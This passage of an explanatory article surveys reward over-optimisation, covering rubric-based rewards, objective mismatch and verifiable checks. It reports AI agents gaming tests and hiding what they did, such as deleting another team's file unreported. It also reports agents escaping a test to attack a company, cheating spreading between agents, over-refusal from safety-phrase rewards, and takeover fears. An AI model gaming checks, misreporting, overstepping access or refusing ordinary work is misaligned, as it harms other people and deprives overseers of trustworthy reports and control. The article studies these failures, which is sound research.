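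They then examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave scores that roughly followed a bell curve on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. A generator that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward and diverge from the original generator by about 13 nats. This suggests that the catastrophic case does not apply to these two models, although future rewards may have heavier tails.

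However, light tails do not prevent ordinary over-optimisation. In the programming exercise, no score is above 1.5, so the tail is very light. The search still fails because error and quality are not independent, and the highest scores all belong to worthless programs. Kwa and colleagues expect that error and quality are usually not independent in practice either.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

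*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors about the best outputs cause most of the loss in quality. Suppose we rank the original generator's outputs by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A proxy uses the same set of scores but may assign them to different outputs. With β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum is 1.3 nats from the original generator whatever order the proxy gives, but its true quality depends heavily on which outputs the proxy misranks.

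| Proxy's ranking | Average true rank of the outputs |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.90 |
| Top half in reverse order | 0.60 |

Without any training, the average rank is 0.50. If the proxy puts the top half in reverse order, optimising harder brings the average back towards 0.50, because the output the proxy scores highest has the median true rank.

A reward model needs examples of excellent answers to learn how to rank them, but the original generator rarely writes any. Stronger models can supply them, but a reward model trained on their answers may learn to reward superficial habits of those models instead. Zhang and colleagues therefore use *rubrics*. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that those criteria carry.

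To make the rubric better at separating top answers, the program scores a pool of answers from strong models and picks the two highest. GPT-4.1 describes how they differ and adds or changes criteria to reflect the difference, and the program repeats the process. In one medical example, two answers tied until the rubric included a criterion for saying that the patient urgently needed a scan.

The team used these rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

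| Training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on strong answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Models trained on the initial rubrics did worse on general prompts and health than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning. In longer runs, the rubric-trained models peaked early and then declined quickly. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

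On pairs of strong answers, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time and the most refined ones 47.9%, counting ties as disagreement. Even the better rubrics often fail to separate strong answers. The win rates may also be too high, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The team used the same model for both so that differences in preference between rubric writer and judge would not affect the comparison. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from experts, the score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

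### Three links that can fail

Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* applies the idea of objective mismatch to learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model, train a generator against it, and then evaluate the generator on other tests. Each stage has its own measure of success, and developers often assume an improvement on one measure will carry over to the others.

Training a generator against a reward model fails when the generator exploits the reward model's errors. Developers often spend extra compute looking for a stable run in which the reward keeps rising. The reward may keep rising only because it is easy to raise, so selecting for such runs can worsen the mismatch between reward and output quality.

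The reward model may also fail to match the evaluation. Reward models typically predict 60% to 75% of people's choices on held-out pairs. Nobody knows how much of the remainder is error and how much is disagreement among people, so the highest possible accuracy is unclear. The pairs also come from a fixed collection that may not resemble what users later ask. If the two answers in most pairs are easy to tell apart, good average accuracy is weak evidence that the model can rank the excellent answers that training will eventually produce.

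Finally, training can raise the reward while damaging abilities that the reward does not cover. Lambert and Calandra consider this the smallest cause of mismatch but the easiest to observe. For example, Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. They suggest that reward models overvalue certain phrases, such as safety warnings, and that training then leads the generator to overuse them. They argue a position and do not measure how much each cause contributes.

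### Rewards that a program checks

Running the program or checking the proof replaces the learned reward model and removes many of these errors. A pass-or-fail result also limits the harm from the remaining errors, because a wrong program that passes can only tie with a correct one. If 1% of programs are correct and 0.1% are wrong but pass the tests, 91% of passing programs are correct, however many samples the user draws. The 1,000-sample search now returns a correct program 91% of the time, up from 37%.

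This protection is weaker on hard problems. If only 0.01% of programs are correct and 0.1% are incorrect but still pass the tests, 9% of passing programs are correct. The same flaw in the tests does far more harm when correct programs are rare, which is when users most need to draw many samples.

Tests cover only some inputs, so a program can pass by storing the expected answers to those inputs. An AI agent that can edit files may change the tests instead. A proof checker is much harder to cheat, but the statement it checks may still differ from what the user meant.

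*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as an agent satisfying a task's checks but violating its intent. Reward hacking is hard to measure because human inspectors and AI judges can both miss it. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in computer tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In November 2026, the rates for newly tested models were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20 models tested.

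In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Cheating in these tests therefore includes harmful shortcuts as well as tampering with a score.

The differences between models are large, but the individual rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a measured rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Measured rates can also be too low when they depend on spotting the cheating afterwards. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to monitor its own tests for cheating and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases.

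### Are limits and better checks enough?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, fears that these failures will become much more serious. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Christiano, speaking at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

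Over-optimisation in a fixed test would lead to a takeover only if cheating also carried over to new situations and people failed to stop it there. There is some evidence that cheating carries over. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. Faisal also says that in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

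*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating among groups of agents, using six leading models. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted on an earlier problem, 70% cheated on a new one, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. This shows that cheating can spread through examples in an agent's working record rather than through training.

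One reply to Christiano is that developers can limit optimisation and improve the checks. In the programming exercise, stopping at 100 samples gives an average true reward of 0.74, close to the best this scorer allows. Developers could use Aouad and colleagues' formula to set such a limit, and better rubrics allow more training before quality declines. The low cheating rates of some recent models suggest that high rates are avoidable.

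But finding the right place to stop requires some measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues had a gold model that was correct by definition, whereas developers usually have to rely on human ratings, which are expensive and can be wrong in the same way as the reward model. A limit found for one method also may not suit another, since Gao and colleagues found that true quality peaks at a much larger KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N.

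In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, so stopping cheating may require hiding the examples from other agents as well as detecting them. Even a 0.8% cheating rate would mean about 8,000 cases in a million similar tasks. The reply is most convincing for work such as formal proofs, where a checker can examine every step and people can agree on the correct statement of the theorem. It is much less convincing for long tasks whose results people cannot easily judge, because it is then hard to build a good check and to know when to stop optimising.
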